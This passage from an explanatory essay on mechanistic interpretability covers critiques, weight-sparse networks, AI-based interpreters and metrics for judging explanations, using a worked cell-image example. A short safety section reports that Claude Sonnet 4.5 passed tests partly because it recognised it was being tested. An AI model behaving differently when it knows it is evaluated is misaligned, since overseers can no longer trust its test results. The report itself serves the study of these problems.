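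Other critics want less of this research. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) asserts that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. That is too strong, since researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names state capitals could then change its answer predictably. Google DeepMind argues more narrowly that complete reverse-engineering is one of several approaches that might work, and that most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere. It prefers other work partly because it wants results within about ten years.

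### Readable networks and automatic interpreters

Some researchers prefer to build networks that are easier to explain. The OpenAI model that closes quotation marks is one example. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such models with ordinary ones that predict text about equally well. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models, and removing them severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain many of the remaining weights individually, which they could not do in ordinary models.

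Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest models. Efficiency would matter less for a cell-image model with 100 million weights. But a readable model trained from scratch might recognise helices differently from the model that prompted the question. The OpenAI researchers are working on this problem with bridges, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing one. They start from the existing model and train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a mixture of layers from both models still works.

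The interpretability company Goodfire wants to go further and use what researchers learn about a model to control what the model learns next. Its essay *Intentional Design* describes the aim as shaping what a model takes from each training example. If this worked, developers would know more about where an ability came from because they would have guided how it formed. The essay sets out the company's own plans, so it is weak evidence that the approach will succeed.

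Another proposal is to leave most of the interpretation to AI. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce argued for this in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025). Steinhardt thinks that practical projects often neglect how a network builds complex computations from simpler ones, and that people may be unable to reverse-engineer a network completely. An AI assistant could instead learn to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and would improve with more data and computing power.

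In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this kind. One part compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions about the model using only this list. People can inspect the list to see what information the answer drew on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own features and the effects of changing their activations. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers, so errors in those methods could carry over into the descriptions.

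Barez and colleagues warn that an automatic interpreter can repeat one mistake across every feature it describes, and that people may trust its reports too much because they look thorough. They recommend that experts check a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%, and that researchers test some explanations with interventions. An AI assistant might also predict a cell-image model's answers perfectly without being able to help a biologist understand the model, unless its training also rewarded it for helping people predict those answers. Steinhardt proposes adding such a reward.

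### How to judge a proposed explanation

Researchers need a way to tell a good explanation from one that is merely plausible. In one invented example, a cell-image model has an extra final layer that labels proteins at a membrane as having either a helix or a fatty anchor. It is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers propose that it recognises helices by a faint signal in the endoplasmic reticulum.

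If they are correct, the explanation should help people predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues measure this as

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If biologists who have read the explanation correctly predict the model's label for 83% of new proteins, and biologists who have not read it do so for 64%, the explanation improves prediction accuracy by 19 percentage points. It has to work for proteins that the researchers did not use to develop it.

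It also has to survive interventions.

| Change to the model | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Erase the proposed signal | 52% |
| Erase a random direction | 69% |
| Keep only the proposed circuit | 66% |

Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a component is by the share of performance that disappears with it:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / normal performance)

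Here this gives 1 − 52/70 = 0.26, which understates the signal's role because guessing would still be right half the time. Erasing the signal removes 18 of the model's 20 points above chance, so the signal accounts for 90% of the ability. The circuit alone keeps 16 of the 20 points, or 80%. The researchers would also check that erasing the signal does not damage unrelated abilities, such as recognising mitochondria.

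These results are averages. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* separates three kinds of claim that need increasingly strong evidence. A probe can show that the signal correlates with the labels. Erasing the signal can show that it affects the labels in general. Neither method shows why the model gave a particular protein the wrong label, or what change would have corrected it.

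The explanation should also predict the model's labels better than simpler explanations do. If the rule "the model answers 'helix' whenever the protein is abundant" predicts them just as well, the endoplasmic reticulum adds nothing to the explanation. The researchers should repeat their analysis on an untrained network too.

Researchers can use different random seeds to repeat the analysis or to retrain the model, and these test different things. If repeating only the analysis turns up a different signal each time, they have no reliable explanation of this model. If a retrained copy relies on a different signal, their explanation may still be correct, but only for the first copy. The biologist would want to know whether the signal is a general clue to helices or an accident of one training run.

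Finally, the researchers should state what they cannot explain. The circuit does not account for a fifth of the ability, and they may have tested only one type of cell. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting failures as well as successes, though they acknowledge that any pass mark is partly arbitrary and that studies with people are expensive. Even if an explanation passes every test, other explanations might pass them too.

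### What science and safety lose without an explanation

Without an explanation, biologists could use the cell-image model to sort proteins but would learn little from it about cells. They would not know whether the model had found a new effect of helices or a quirk of the microscope. An explanation might teach them something new, as explanations have in other fields. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites a study in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess-playing AI. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers who looked inside a model that detects Alzheimer's disease found a new class of biomarker, a measurable sign of the disease.

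A common reply is that people can rely on a result they have checked, even if they do not understand how a model produced it. Biohub's researchers could test in the laboratory whether a protein designed by ESMFold2 binds to its target without knowing how the model designed it. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had developed thermodynamics, and aircraft before there was a good theory of flight.

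The reply is right about results that people can check one at a time. If a designed protein binds, it has passed the relevant test, however the model arrived at it. But biologists learn little from that test about the next design, and they don't learn which feature of this protein made it bind. The steam engine also supports the case for seeking explanations, because thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines.

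In AI safety, people often need to know how a model will behave in situations they have not tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests, but researchers had to change its activations to discover that the result depended on the model recognising the test. A partial explanation was enough to expose that problem but not to rule out others. Simon and colleagues add that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

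Developers who don't know how a harmful tendency formed can try to suppress it in the finished model, but they may produce it again in the next one. They may be able to get some warning. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a model's activations before a round of further training helped predict how well it would score on safety tests afterwards.

The hospital falls between these cases. It could use its own microscope to test the cell-image model on a few hundred proteins whose structure is already known. If the model did well, the hospital could reasonably use it for similar proteins without an explanation. The hospital would need to repeat the test after changing the microscope or the stain, because nobody could tell which changes would matter without knowing what the model uses in the images.
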